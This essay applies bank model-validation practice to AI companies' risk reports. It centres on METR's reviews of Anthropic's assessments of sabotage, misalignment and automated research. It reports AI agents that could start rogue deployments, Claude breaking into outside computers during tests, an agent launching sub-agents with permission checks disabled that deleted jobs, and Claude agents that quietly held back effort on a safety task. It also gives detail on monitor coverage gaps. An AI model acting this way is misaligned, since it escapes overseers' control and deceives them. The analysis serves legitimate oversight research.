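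Even a perfect survey would have left the argument incomplete. Anthropic reasoned that the risk was low because Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research. But if AI systems did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results, progress could speed up enormously even with humans still choosing the direction. METR was therefore unsure whether the lack of full automation was enough to conclude that the risk was low. It also thought Anthropic was probably right to assume that AI research would be automated before other dangerous kinds of research, but wanted an explicit argument for this.

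METR (2026) said it would probably have disagreed with the "very low" rating if it had relied on the original report alone. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of public reports that the system had automated any key field.

This is a reasonable way to reach a conclusion about Opus 4.6, but it does not validate Anthropic's method. A bank validator who found a flawed model with a plausible forecast would still send the model back, because the bank will use it again next quarter. Some of the evidence that supported Anthropic's conclusion came from months of public use, and a company deciding whether to release a new system will not have such evidence.

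### Back-testing

A bank validator can also compare a model's outputs with real outcomes. The Federal Reserve considers this useful for testing expert judgement too, in models that depend heavily on it. The best-known form is back-testing, which is easiest for value-at-risk models because a new result arrives every trading day.

Losses should exceed the estimate of a correct one-day 99% value-at-risk model on 1% of days, or about 2.5 times in 250 trading days, though the actual number will vary by chance. Under rules dating from 1996, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, sorts models into three zones by the number of exceedances over 250 days. Up to four put a model in the green zone. Five to nine put it in the yellow zone, where the bank generally has to hold more capital. Ten or more put it in the red zone, where supervisors presume that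 the model is wrong.

The table shows how likely a model is to land in each zone, if exceedances on different days are independent.

| True share of days with a larger loss | Expected exceedances | Green (0–4) | Yellow (5–9) | Red (10 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (correct model) | 2.5 | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.02% |
| 2% | 5 | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 3% | 7.5 | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 5% | 12.5 | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

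A model that lets through twice as many large losses as it should has a 44% chance of a green result. The test's *power*, or its chance of catching this bad model, is therefore only 56%, even if we count a yellow result as a catch. More data would help. Over 1,000 days, a limit of 14 exceedances would wrongly flag a correct model about 8% of the time and pass the bad model only about 10% of the time. But collecting that much data takes four years, during which the bank's portfolio and the markets may change.

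Back-testing also doesn't measure how far a loss exceeds the value-at-risk. If the value-at-risk is $50 million, losses of $51 million and $500 million each count as one exceedance.

### Three thousand years

Suppose an AI company claims that the risk of a catastrophe is below one in 1,000 per year. If the risk were exactly one in 1,000, the chance of going *n* years without a catastrophe would be 0.999 to the power *n*. This chance falls below 5% after 2,995 years, so it would take that long without a catastrophe to rule out a risk that high with 95% confidence. For the safety case that Buhl and colleagues sketched, with its target of one in ten million per year, the same test would take about 30 million years.

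A year without a catastrophe is almost no evidence that the yearly risk is low. Someone who initially considers yearly risks of 0.1% and 10% equally likely should, after such a year, put the probability of the lower figure at about 53%. Combining the records of several companies does not help much either. Twenty companies would need 150 years to accumulate 3,000 company-years, and their systems change so quickly that the early years would be weak evidence about the later ones.

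How much weight METR can put on public use without serious trouble therefore depends on the claim it is meant to support. Millions of people can try to get a released system to do research, so if it could replace a researcher, somebody would probably notice within months. This makes public use good evidence about what Opus 4.6 can do, but much weaker evidence about rare sabotage. METR wrote in March that it would have been less confident in its conclusion without the weeks of public use that had passed with no major incident or dramatic new ability. The lack of new abilities was more informative than the lack of incidents.

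### What could stand in for a track record

Validators can test some of the steps that lead to a catastrophe, even if they cannot count catastrophes. A company could predict what share of planted sabotage attempts its monitors will catch, how its next system will score on a test, or how many serious incidents it will find in the next six months. If it gives 40 unrelated events a 5% chance each, about two should happen. If eight happen, the company was almost certainly overconfident, because eight or more would happen less than once in 1,000 times if its probabilities were right.

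Companies would have to write predictions that somebody can score. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, observes that companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that outsiders can cleanly verify or falsify. A rating such as "somewhat unlikely" is compatible with almost any result. Tests of individual steps have still been useful. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a METR staff member spent three weeks in February and March 2026 attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. If Anthropic had first predicted how many the tester would find, the exercise would also have tested the company's judgement.

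Good predictions about intermediate steps would not prove that the last steps are right. For example, monitors might catch 95% of the attacks that a human tester invents and still miss attacks by an AI system with information about how the monitors work.

Near misses are more common than catastrophes and can change a risk rating. Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk to "low" in August 2026 because of incidents in cybersecurity tests. Senior staff disagreed about the change, according to a review by Claude described in The Next Web.

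Near misses are valuable because they show which defence failed, but they can't supply the missing statistics. Suppose a company records 50 near misses in five years and none becomes a catastrophe. We can then be 95% confident that fewer than 5.8% of such near misses would become one. At ten near misses a year, the yearly risk of catastrophe could still be as high as 45%. Five years without a catastrophe would give the same limit even if nobody had recorded any near misses.

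The number of near misses a company finds also depends on how hard it looks. Anthropic found the fourth case of Claude breaking into a real organisation's computers only because it was assembling transcripts to share with METR. All four cases happened in tests built by the same outside partner, so as evidence about what goes wrong they are closer to one near miss than to four.

### Repeating the calculation and changing the assumptions

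Replication means that someone else works from the same data and sees whether they get the same answer. In its public report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the internal version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate in that version was a speedup of just under two times, and it considered a true figure above two plausible, though it thought the estimate more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". Anthropic's public statement was accurate, but it gave the impression that the speedup was further from two than the company's own data indicated.

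METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the systems Anthropic had in July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those systems had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

A sensitivity test changes an assumption to see how far the answer moves. METR ran one in a companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The study used an index that combines many tests of AI ability to estimate how much faster Anthropic's systems had improved since October 2025 than before. The main analysis gave 1.9 times as fast, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8, as Brinsa reports. That range covered only the uncertainty in each system's score. When METR changed its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed,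 the estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

On its own, the first range would rule out a speedup in progress of less than 50%, but the second includes almost no speedup. Most of the METR team used other evidence as well and settled on a factor of about two, though they said that 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. Outsiders cannot fully repeat the exercise because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

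METR also had informal polls in which Anthropic's staff estimated, on average, that the best internal system made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but it gave the polls little weight. Even if the estimates were right, a researcher who sets up experiments 12 times faster may still have to wait as long for a training run to finish.

### A rival assessment

Banks often compare a model with one that a different team built for the same purpose. The closest equivalent in AI is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which came out in May and covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR wrote its own risk assessment instead of checking someone else's.

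METR asked whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It divided the question into means (what harmful things the agents could do), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether the safeguards would let them succeed). Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal system, including its unedited written reasoning, and answered questions about how the company used and monitored AI. METR combined this with its own tests and public research.

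METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust against attempts to find them and shut them down. It expected the robustness of such deployments to increase substantially in the following months.

At about the same time, Anthropic had rated the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 as very low but not negligible. The two conclusions are compatible, since a small rogue deployment that staff can easily shut down is unlikely to end in catastrophe. But METR's version is much more informative about how things could go wrong and what is preventing it. METR also predicted that rogue deployments will become harder to stop, which it could check when it repeats the exercise, tentatively planned for late 2026.

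A rival assessment is most useful when its errors are independent of the original's. METR chose its own scenario and its own way of dividing up the problem, so it was less likely to repeat an omission by Anthropic's analysts. It still depended on the companies for much of its information, and a system that could recognise tests might have misled METR as easily as its developer. The same assessment also covered four companies, so if METR overlooked something, it probably overlooked it at all four.

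Neither METR nor Anthropic gave a probability, so nobody can tell how far apart their estimates were.

### Ongoing monitoring

A model can be sound when a bank approves it and stop working later. Suppose the bank with the 2% default forecast begins lending to self-employed people, whose incomes vary more. The validator tracks changes in the mix of borrowers and compares actual defaults with the forecast every quarter. The bank has decided in advance what happens if defaults differ too much from the forecast. For example, if defaults stay above 3% for two quarters, the statisticians must rebuild the model, and in the meantime the bank adds a margin to its reserves.

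An AI company can do the same with the assumptions in a risk report. It would list the events that could make each assumption false, such as a new system, better tools, a new group of users or a test becoming too easy. It would then check for these events between reports. It would also have to check that its safeguards are still switched on.

Anthropic's feedback platforms for contractors show why. The company left its biological weapons filters off on these platforms from May 2025, when it first released systems with the filters, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web, which quotes Anthropic's August report. rud.is gives the same dates and figures from its own reading of the report. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but Anthropic thinks that someone with bad intentions could probably have got a job with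 one of the vendors.

The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It stopped the filters from blocking anything or recording what they would have blocked, so the log would have shown no signs of trouble, whatever the contractors were typing.

When Anthropic discovered the gap, it had Claude Sonnet 5 review everything people had written on the platforms. Claude flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises in which people deliberately tried to get harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the transcripts from the exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world danger. It also concluded that other undiscovered problems of this kind were now more likely.

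That second conclusion matters more for the risk model. Anthropic's February report had not considered these platforms at all, and there may be other places the company has not thought to check. A simple routine test could have exposed the gap almost immediately. Every day, a program could send a known harmful request through each platform and confirm that the filter blocks it and the log records it. The absence of any recorded warnings should also have looked suspicious, because people were deliberately writing harmful prompts on these platforms.

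METR was reviewing the same February report when the gap ended, but it had not examined the sections on chemical and biological weapons. A reader who knew only that METR had reviewed the report could easily have assumed that an outsider had checked these safeguards too.

Monitoring can also cover too little traffic to catch a problem. One Anthropic monitor reads both the prompt and the system's output. According to rud.is, it checked 25% of the potentially consequential actions by common coding agents, but only 0.2% of other internal traffic in which a system used tools. If a system misbehaved in 100 exchanges in that other traffic, and Anthropic sampled each one independently, the monitor would have about an 18% chance of reading at least one. Another monitor covered more traffic but read only the output.

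Some agents were outside this monitoring altogether. An Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted many jobs. Staff learned about these agents from the deletions. Anthropic believes the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

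### The October 2026 review

Jurkovic and colleagues conducted METR's review of Anthropic's August assessment of misalignment. The review was fairly light, but it was the most critical of Anthropic's methods. Their best guess was that the risk from the systems Anthropic had in July was indeed low, mainly because they thought those systems were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and to its training of the systems to behave well.

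This is a narrower basis than Anthropic used for its own argument, which also relied on how its systems tend to behave and on its safeguards. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Claude Mythos 5 produced a similar criticism when Anthropic asked it to compare a draft with internal records. It described one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports", The Next Web reports. Mythos 5 was one of the systems under assessment, so its assessment was not independent, but Anthropic agreed the criticism was fair.

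The reviewers were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. A validator can calculate that a seriously wrong value-at-risk model has a 44% chance of passing, but nobody has an equivalent figure for a risk report. One way to estimate it would be to give the assessment team a system that other staff had secretly trained to misbehave, and see whether the team still rated the risk as low. A single trial would show little, but a series would give some idea of how often a dangerous system is rated low-risk.

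If Jurkovic and colleagues are right that the risk is low mainly because the systems' ability is limited, a company has to know when that ability is no longer limited. That is becoming harder. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's clearest tests of its systems' research ability have become too easy to measure further gains.

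## Effective challenge

US bank regulators use the term "effective challenge" for criticism that can get a model changed. Finding a flaw in a risk model makes nobody safer until someone fixes it. In May 2026, METR showed that Anthropic's staff survey could not support the conclusion Anthropic drew from it, but METR had no power to make the company run a better survey.

SR 11-7 described effective challenge as critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and bring about changes. Under that guidance, effective challenge depended on incentives, competence and influence. Reviewers have stronger incentives to speak up if they work separately from the people who built the model, and if the bank's pay and culture reward criticism. Competence is the technical skill to find problems. Influence comes from formal authority, stature within the bank and the backing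 of senior managers. SR 26-2, issued by the Federal Reserve and the other agencies, instead lists expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to get changes made.

The older wording, "incentives", covers more than "independence". A validator in a separate department may look independent but hope for a job with the team whose model she is checking. Under the older wording, a bank clearly has to consider that too.

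Suppose a bank forecasts that 2% of its mortgages will default, using data that leave out the last housing slump. An analyst in another department notices the omission and writes a memo, but the head of lending can ignore it. A board member could block the model but doesn't know enough statistics to see what is missing. The head of lending understands the data and could order a new model, but her bonus depends on how many mortgages the bank sells. Each of them lacks one of the three conditions, so the bank keeps using the 2% forecast. If the analyst could take the memo directly to the board member, they might get the forecast changed. This is one reason to let reviewers report to the board without going through the managers they criticise.

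We can illustrate this with invented numbers. In the earlier example, a company stated a risk of 0.1%, its argument had a 20% chance of a serious flaw, and the risk given a flaw was 5%. Suppose reviewers notice 80% of serious flaws and report 90% of those they notice. If the company fixes 90% of the reported flaws, the chance of a remaining flaw falls to about 7%, and the total risk falls from 1.1% to about 0.4%. If it fixes only 10% of them, the total risk falls only to about 1.0%, even though the reviewers are just as skilled and honest.

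### Challenge, validation, red-teaming and audit

Effective challenge is a standard that any kind of review can meet or miss. Suppose an AI company claims that its monitors catch 95% of sabotage attempts. Red-teamers attack the monitors to see what gets through. Validators ask whether those attacks resemble what an AI system would try, and whether the results support the 95% figure. Internal auditors check that the red-teaming and validation took place before the company relied on the figure, and that someone dealt with the problems found. If all of them do their jobs but the company still reports 95% after learning that the true figure is lower, their reviews don't amount to effective challenge, because they didn't change the claim.

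Even when a company responds, outsiders may not know how well. METR's *Updates* page reports that a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this, as Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes.

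### Reviewers inside AI companies

Anthropic's alignment stress-testing team looks for ways that the company's safety work could fail. The team reviewed the 2025 pilot sabotage report, and Anthropic published that review alongside METR's. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) records that Anthropic gave METR the team's draft review for the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6.

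The team easily meets the expertise condition. Its members know how Anthropic trains and tests its systems, and they can ask colleagues about what a report leaves out. Their standing is weaker, because the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision and need not act on internal comments.

Independence is the largest problem. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that outside evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. Employees who own Anthropic shares would fail that test. They may still be frank, but a finding that delays a release could cost them money.

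Sharing the internal review with METR partly makes up for this, because METR can see which objections the company received and ask what it did about them. But an outsider who reads the insiders' list of problems first may spend less time looking for others, which would make the two reviews less independent.

Under its April 2025 framework, OpenAI assigns this work to a standing Safety Advisory Group made up of the company's own safety leaders. The group reviews the evidence about a new system and recommends safeguards to OpenAI's leaders, who can accept or reject them. A committee of the board oversees those decisions.

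Google DeepMind's councils have more formal power. Under the company's February 2025 framework, they review and approve its response when a system reaches an early warning level for a dangerous capability. Shane Legg led one of them, the AGI Safety Council. As a co-founder of Google DeepMind, he has the expertise and standing to get a risk model changed, but he is hardly independent of the company.

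These descriptions come from the companies' policies, which contain little about how the bodies behave in practice. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' safety frameworks on 65 criteria, including some on risk governance. Outsiders can learn from a framework who is supposed to review a risk assessment, but not how often the reviewers have got one changed. Companies could publish how many changes their internal reviewers asked for and how many of those were made.

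In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), Jonas Schuett argued that internal auditors who report to the board, independently of senior management, could find ineffective risk practices and give directors a more accurate picture of the risk. Schuett added that they could also be a contact point for whistleblowers. The argument is based on practice in other industries, not on a test in an AI company.

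Anthropic's missing biological weapons filters show where auditors might help. Auditors could ask for a list of every place where people use Claude, and for proof that the filters were on in each, without having to judge how dangerous Claude's knowledge of biology was. The staff survey would have been harder to audit. Auditors could have noticed that Anthropic followed up only the worrying answers, but they would have needed some expertise in surveys to see that "below 50%" was too coarse an option.

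### METR's terms

METR, which has done more than any other outside organisation to review AI companies' risk assessments, depends on donations. It says that it has not accepted funding from AI companies and cannot accept donations made by, or at the direction of, employees of frontier AI companies. It does accept large numbers of free tokens, the units in which companies measure and sell the use of their systems. According to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR takes no compensation for its risk assessments.

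METR has one less reason to please the company because it works unpaid, but it still depends on the company for access. A paid auditor with a fixed contract could be in a stronger position than an unpaid reviewer whom the company can dismiss.

The terms of access changed quickly in the autumn of 2026. When Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed Anthropic's assessment of misalignment, Anthropic could redact any part of their review or veto it, but did neither. The reviewers made small changes after hearing from Anthropic, including an improvement to their methods, but did not change their conclusions.

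A veto matters even if the company never uses it, because reviewers who know their work could be blocked may soften their criticism to get it published. And if a company commissions ten reviews and blocks the two in which reviewers concluded that its systems were dangerous, the public sees eight reassuring reviews and no sign that any are missing. Anthropic let a very critical review appear, so there is no evidence that it used its power this way. But the reviewers still agreed that the risk was low, and a company has much more reason to block a review when the reviewers think the risk is high.

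On 15 October, five days before that review came out, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". The Japanese news editor Kanehiro Akinai (2026) reports that the team has six members, with nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment staff. Anthropic also gave them company computers and a place to work, and it cannot veto the publication of their analysis.

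METR's assessment of how fast AI research was accelerating at Anthropic, published on 5 November, shows the benefits and limits of greater access.

| | Misalignment review, 20 October | Acceleration assessment, 5 November |
|---|---|---|
| What METR used | The internal version of the risk report | Internal data on tests, computing power, headcount and AI use, and about 15 interviews |
| Effort | Fairly light | About two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks |
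| Anthropic's control over publication | Could redact or veto | Could redact non-public information |
| What Anthropic removed | Nothing | Most of the evidence that METR found most informative |

Anthropic removed nothing from the review it had more control over, probably because METR had seen far less secret material. A reviewer with deeper access can reach better conclusions but may be less able to show readers why those conclusions are right.

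Anthropic told METR that it made the redactions to withhold confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. This is a legitimate safety concern as well as a commercial one, since a faster race could leave every company less time to check its systems. But a company would give the same reason if the evidence were merely embarrassing, and outsiders cannot tell the two cases apart.

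METR had one protection against this. Its approach to risk assessment, published on 14 October, allowed it to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR used this to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can't use the table to check METR's conclusion, but they can see how much they are taking on trust. According to Bot Mutiny, METR wrote that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

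A company can also leave evidence out of its report without marking the gap. In its review of Anthropic's case on automated research in May, METR noted that the report contained no specific redactions, though METR had seen relevant evidence that was not public. METR did not judge whether leaving that evidence out was appropriate. An unmarked omission is harder for readers to challenge than a blacked-out paragraph, because they don't know that anything is missing.

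### The dispute over METR's independence

Between the announcement of embedded evaluators in September and the start of METR's new access, the blogger SE Gyges attacked the whole arrangement in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026). Gyges argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it is not independent enough, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. These reasons closely match the conditions for effective challenge. Gyges was replying to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors that regulators place in banks.

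METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably fail the independence rules for financial auditors, which can disqualify an auditor for close personal relationships with a client.

Gyges also traces METR's funding. Free tokens save money for an organisation that would otherwise have to buy them. METR's recent funding also includes $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. The programme's money came from Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work whose main backers are investors in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. Gyges suspects the funders expected RAND's money to reach METR but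 admits having no proof.

The funding argument is the weakest of these. METR reported in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. Even if the suspicion is right, the RAND money would be about a seventh of that, so METR could probably survive without it. METR would also gain little from pleasing a funder whose money passed through two other organisations.

Social ties are harder to dismiss. METR has a conflict of interest policy and says it discloses any conflicts it can't remove, but disclosure does not make someone more willing to accuse a friend of endangering the public. Bot Mutiny reports that one member of METR's team for the November assessment had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. That was sensible, but people who can assess the most advanced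 AI systems are rare and AI companies want to hire them, so the same conflict is likely to come up again.

METR's conduct since September counts against the charge that it is captive to Anthropic. It published the review that called Anthropic's report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment, suggested that Anthropic had perhaps already crossed a warning threshold, and told readers how much evidence the company had removed. A reviewer who mainly wanted to stay on good terms with Anthropic could have avoided all of this.

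METR has agreed with the company's overall rating in all five of its reviews, but this is weak evidence of whether METR is strict or lenient. If the risk really was low each time, both kinds of reviewer would have agreed. Their conclusions would differ only if a company wanted to go ahead when the evidence pointed to a high risk, and METR has not yet published a review of such a case. The company would then also have the strongest motive to choose a more agreeable reviewer.

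Whether METR has too few staff, as Gyges complains, depends on what METR is supposed to do. METR told the press that it has about 35 employees, and its website lists 25 technical staff, while Anthropic has thousands of employees. The November assessment took about 27 person-weeks, which is little for supervising a company of that size. But a few experts can check the reasoning in a written argument, and METR found important gaps in the staff survey without supervising anyone.

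The small numbers limit how much METR can cover. It reviewed the sections of Anthropic's August report on misalignment and automated research, but not the section on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic says it is also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and is in early discussions with others. More reviewers would bring more expertise, but each one adds another way for secrets to leak. METR had two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public AI systems, and later probed METR's infrastructure. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

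Gyges's best-supported argument is about authority. Anthropic can end METR's access, and METR has acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Midway through the November assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making systems more capable and making them safe. METR had not yet reached a conclusion on that check, so nothing suggests that Anthropic was hiding a bad result. But Anthropic decided what METR would examine, and METR could only tell the public.

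Publicity offers some protection. Anthropic fixed many problems in its 2025 pilot report and some weaknesses in its monitoring after METR pointed them out. It also found the fourth of Claude's break-ins while gathering transcripts for METR. Given these real improvements, Gyges goes too far in denying that METR is a meaningful check at all. But none of them required Anthropic to hold back a system or give up a conclusion it wanted to keep.

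A company could give its reviewers more standing without waiting for a law. It could guarantee access for a fixed period, agree on the questions before the work starts, and promise a public reply to every serious objection. It could also let someone other than management choose the reviewer. At Anthropic, that could be the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in the company and elects some of its directors. According to thezvi, the Trust could request an outside review of the August report but had not done so. Gyges goes further, proposing that Anthropic sign a legal agreement giving a real auditor enforceable powers. Gyges also suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to examine its conflicts of interest in public, which METR could do regardless of what Anthropic decided.

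None of this would solve the problem of expertise. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, thinks it is too early to talk about auditing AI companies. She points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught their systems to do well on those tests. A bank's validator can compare a model with decades of established practice, whereas METR's staff may be among the best available reviewers of AI risk models and still lack the methods to find a serious mistake.

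The redactions do more harm because there is no standard way to calculate the risk. If there were, an auditor could certify that a company had followed it without publishing the data. While experts are still working out which evidence matters, other researchers need to see the evidence to find errors in the reasoning. Anthropic proposes to let evaluators see confidential information and then share "evidence and reasoned conclusions" with the public. In November, the public got the conclusions but little of the most important evidence.

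### AI systems as challengers

Human reviewers are scarce, slow and often friends with the people they review, so AI companies have begun to ask AI systems for criticism. For example, Anthropic's August risk report includes a review of the report by Claude. The Next Web reports that Claude could search the company's internal messages, documents and code, and that the review took 24 minutes. Claude criticised one section as too reassuring and pointed out its own conflict of interest.

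No outside expert could have compared a long report with that many records in 24 minutes. A company could repeat such a review for every draft and run a hundred separate reviews, each looking for a different kind of mistake. These reviews would be especially useful for finding omissions, such as an internal disagreement missing from the report.

Claude is much less independent than any employee. Anthropic trained it, can retrain it, and asked it to assess whether systems like itself were dangerous. A misaligned system would have an obvious reason to approve a reassuring report, so an approving review from Claude is very weak evidence that Claude is safe. Criticism is more informative, because a system that wanted to hide its misalignment would usually have no reason to tell people they were being too optimistic, although it might make a few harmless criticisms to appear honest.

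An AI reviewer has only as much standing as the company chooses to give it. Claude cannot resign in protest, speak to a newspaper or refuse to sign a report. Anthropic published Claude's criticism and accepted it as fair, but a company that disliked a review could change the instructions and run it again until it got a more favorable one. To prevent this, the company could commit to the instructions in advance and publish every run.

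It is doubtful that AI systems have the necessary judgement yet. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked AI systems to choose the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. The best system agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. Random guessing would score at least 60% on 92 pairs about 4% of the time, and this was the best of several results, so it is weak evidence of any skill. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with newer systems, two scored close to chance and one, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it.

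Part of the reason may be how companies train these systems. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for good results, has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Newsroom America explains that it is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Criticism of a safety case often has this problem, because it may take years to find out whether the critic was right.

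AI systems are more useful for the parts of a review whose results someone can check. They can recalculate a figure, find two statements that contradict each other, or search a company's records for a document that the report should have mentioned. They still need supervision on these tasks. Anthropic's first search for Claude's break-ins relied on AI agents and missed a whole set of transcripts.

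A larger difficulty is that an AI reviewer may make the same mistakes as the people or systems that wrote the report. If Claude helps write a risk report and then reviews it, it will probably take the same assumptions for granted both times. Repeating the review a hundred times would remove random slips but leave those assumptions in place. A system from another company might notice more, but AI companies train their systems on much of the same text and with similar methods, so it could still miss some of the same errors.

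The problem can also affect outside reviewers. Anthropic gave METR free tokens for the November assessment, which METR used mostly for data analysis. If the tokens were for Claude, as seems likely, METR's check on Anthropic depended partly on Anthropic's own system. METR's staff could catch an obvious error by checking samples of the analysis themselves, but a subtle, consistent bias would be harder to spot.

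Companies could measure how many flaws an AI reviewer finds that human reviewers miss. Suppose staff plant 50 serious flaws in old risk reports, and human reviewers find 35 of them. An AI system that finds 60% of all the flaws should find about nine of the 15 that the humans missed, if the two make mistakes independently, leaving about six that neither found. If the AI system finds only one of those 15, it adds little to the human review. Its overall success rate would be 60% in both cases, so the company would have to record which flaws each reviewer found.

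## Ranking models by importance and limiting the doubtful ones

Few people can review an AI company's risk models well, and each careful review takes them weeks. Banks are also short of validators and have far more models. They list their models in an inventory and rank them by how much harm an error in each could do, which bankers call tiering. The top tier gets the most thorough checks. If a check shows that a model is weak and the bank can't replace it yet, the bank limits how far anyone may rely on it.

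### From list to tier

SR 26-2 contains the parts of such a scheme, but the Federal Reserve and the other agencies let each bank decide how many tiers to have. The bank that expects 2% of its mortgages to default could apply it in six steps.

1. List the model. The inventory includes models under development as well as those in use. The bank records who owns the model, what data it uses, which decisions rely on it, when someone last validated it, and which other models use the same house-price forecast.
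2. Score its exposure. The reserve for $1 billion of mortgages depends on this model, so exposure is high.
3. Score its purpose. Setting reserves matters more than choosing who receives a brochure. Exposure and purpose together give the model's materiality.
4. Score its inherent risk. The model depends on many assumptions and on ten years of data without a housing slump, so this is high too.
5. Assign a tier. High materiality and high inherent risk put the model in the top one.
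6. Let the tier set the checks. The bank might validate a top-tier model fully before using it and again every year. For an immaterial model, it might only watch for changes that would raise the model's tier.

Banks can easily forget to watch for such changes. Suppose a manager notices that the brochure model predicts defaults rather well and starts using it to set interest rates. The model is the same, but a mistake in it could now cost the bank far more. The agencies advise banks to consider further analysis when they extend a model to a new use.

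### Three entries for an AI company

Anthropic's risk reports of February and August 2026 contain good material for three inventory entries. The tiers below are illustrative, not Anthropic's own.

| | Biological misuse model | Misalignment argument | Staff survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company concludes | A catastrophe from AI-assisted weapons is unlikely | Its systems are unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe on their own | Claude Opus 4.6 cannot replace an entry-level researcher |
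| Exposure | Deaths in a pandemic | Harm through eight pathways, some of it irreversible | Apparently small |
| Purpose | Decisions about release and filters | Decisions about release and internal use | Apparently just to gather opinions |
| Inherent risk | Several wide ranges multiplied together | Many claims that depend on one premise | 16 people and coarse answer options |
| Tier | Top | Top | Apparently bottom, but really top |

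The biological model belongs in the top tier under any scoring method. According to thezvi, Anthropic estimates a 1–10% chance that a given well-resourced group tries to develop a new weapon much worse than Covid-19, and a 1–10% chance that an attempt succeeds. It puts the chance that someone uses the weapon, or releases it by accident, at 5–20% per decade. Multiplying these gives a chance of between one in 200,000 and one in 500 for each group. With ten such groups, the total would be about one in 20,000 to one in 50, which matches the lowest and highest overall estimates thezvi reports.

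The top of that range is 400 times the bottom. The first two estimates each contribute a factor of ten and the third a factor of four, so a validator would learn most by trying to narrow one of the first two.

For the misalignment argument, the most useful part of the entry would be a list of its assumptions. If a reviewer found evidence that Claude has strong covert capabilities, the company could look up every conclusion that depends on Claim 1 and reopen it. Anthropic also assumes that its researchers are attentive enough to notice if Claude seriously holds back effort on safety research. The blog post *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* describes an experiment that accidentally tested this assumption. Anthropic had asked several Claude agents to look for training data that seems harmless but makes a system misaligned. One agent was uneasy about the task, decided to only refine existing methods,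 and wrote this decision in the agents' shared notebook. Other agents did the same. The automated scores still looked normal, and staff found out three days later, when someone wondered why progress was slow and read the notebook.

Anthropic's assumption held in this case, but the agents had written down what they were doing. An inventory entry could list such readable notes as a condition, so that the company rechecks the argument if its agents stop leaving them.

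The survey looks minor because it consists of a few questions to 16 colleagues, so its owner could honestly place it in the bottom tier, where nobody would validate it. To judge its importance, the company should ask which conclusions it would have to give up without the survey. In February, one of these was its "very low" rating for automated research. METR (2026) would probably have rejected that rating on Anthropic's evidence alone. An error in the survey could therefore do as much damage as an error in the rating.

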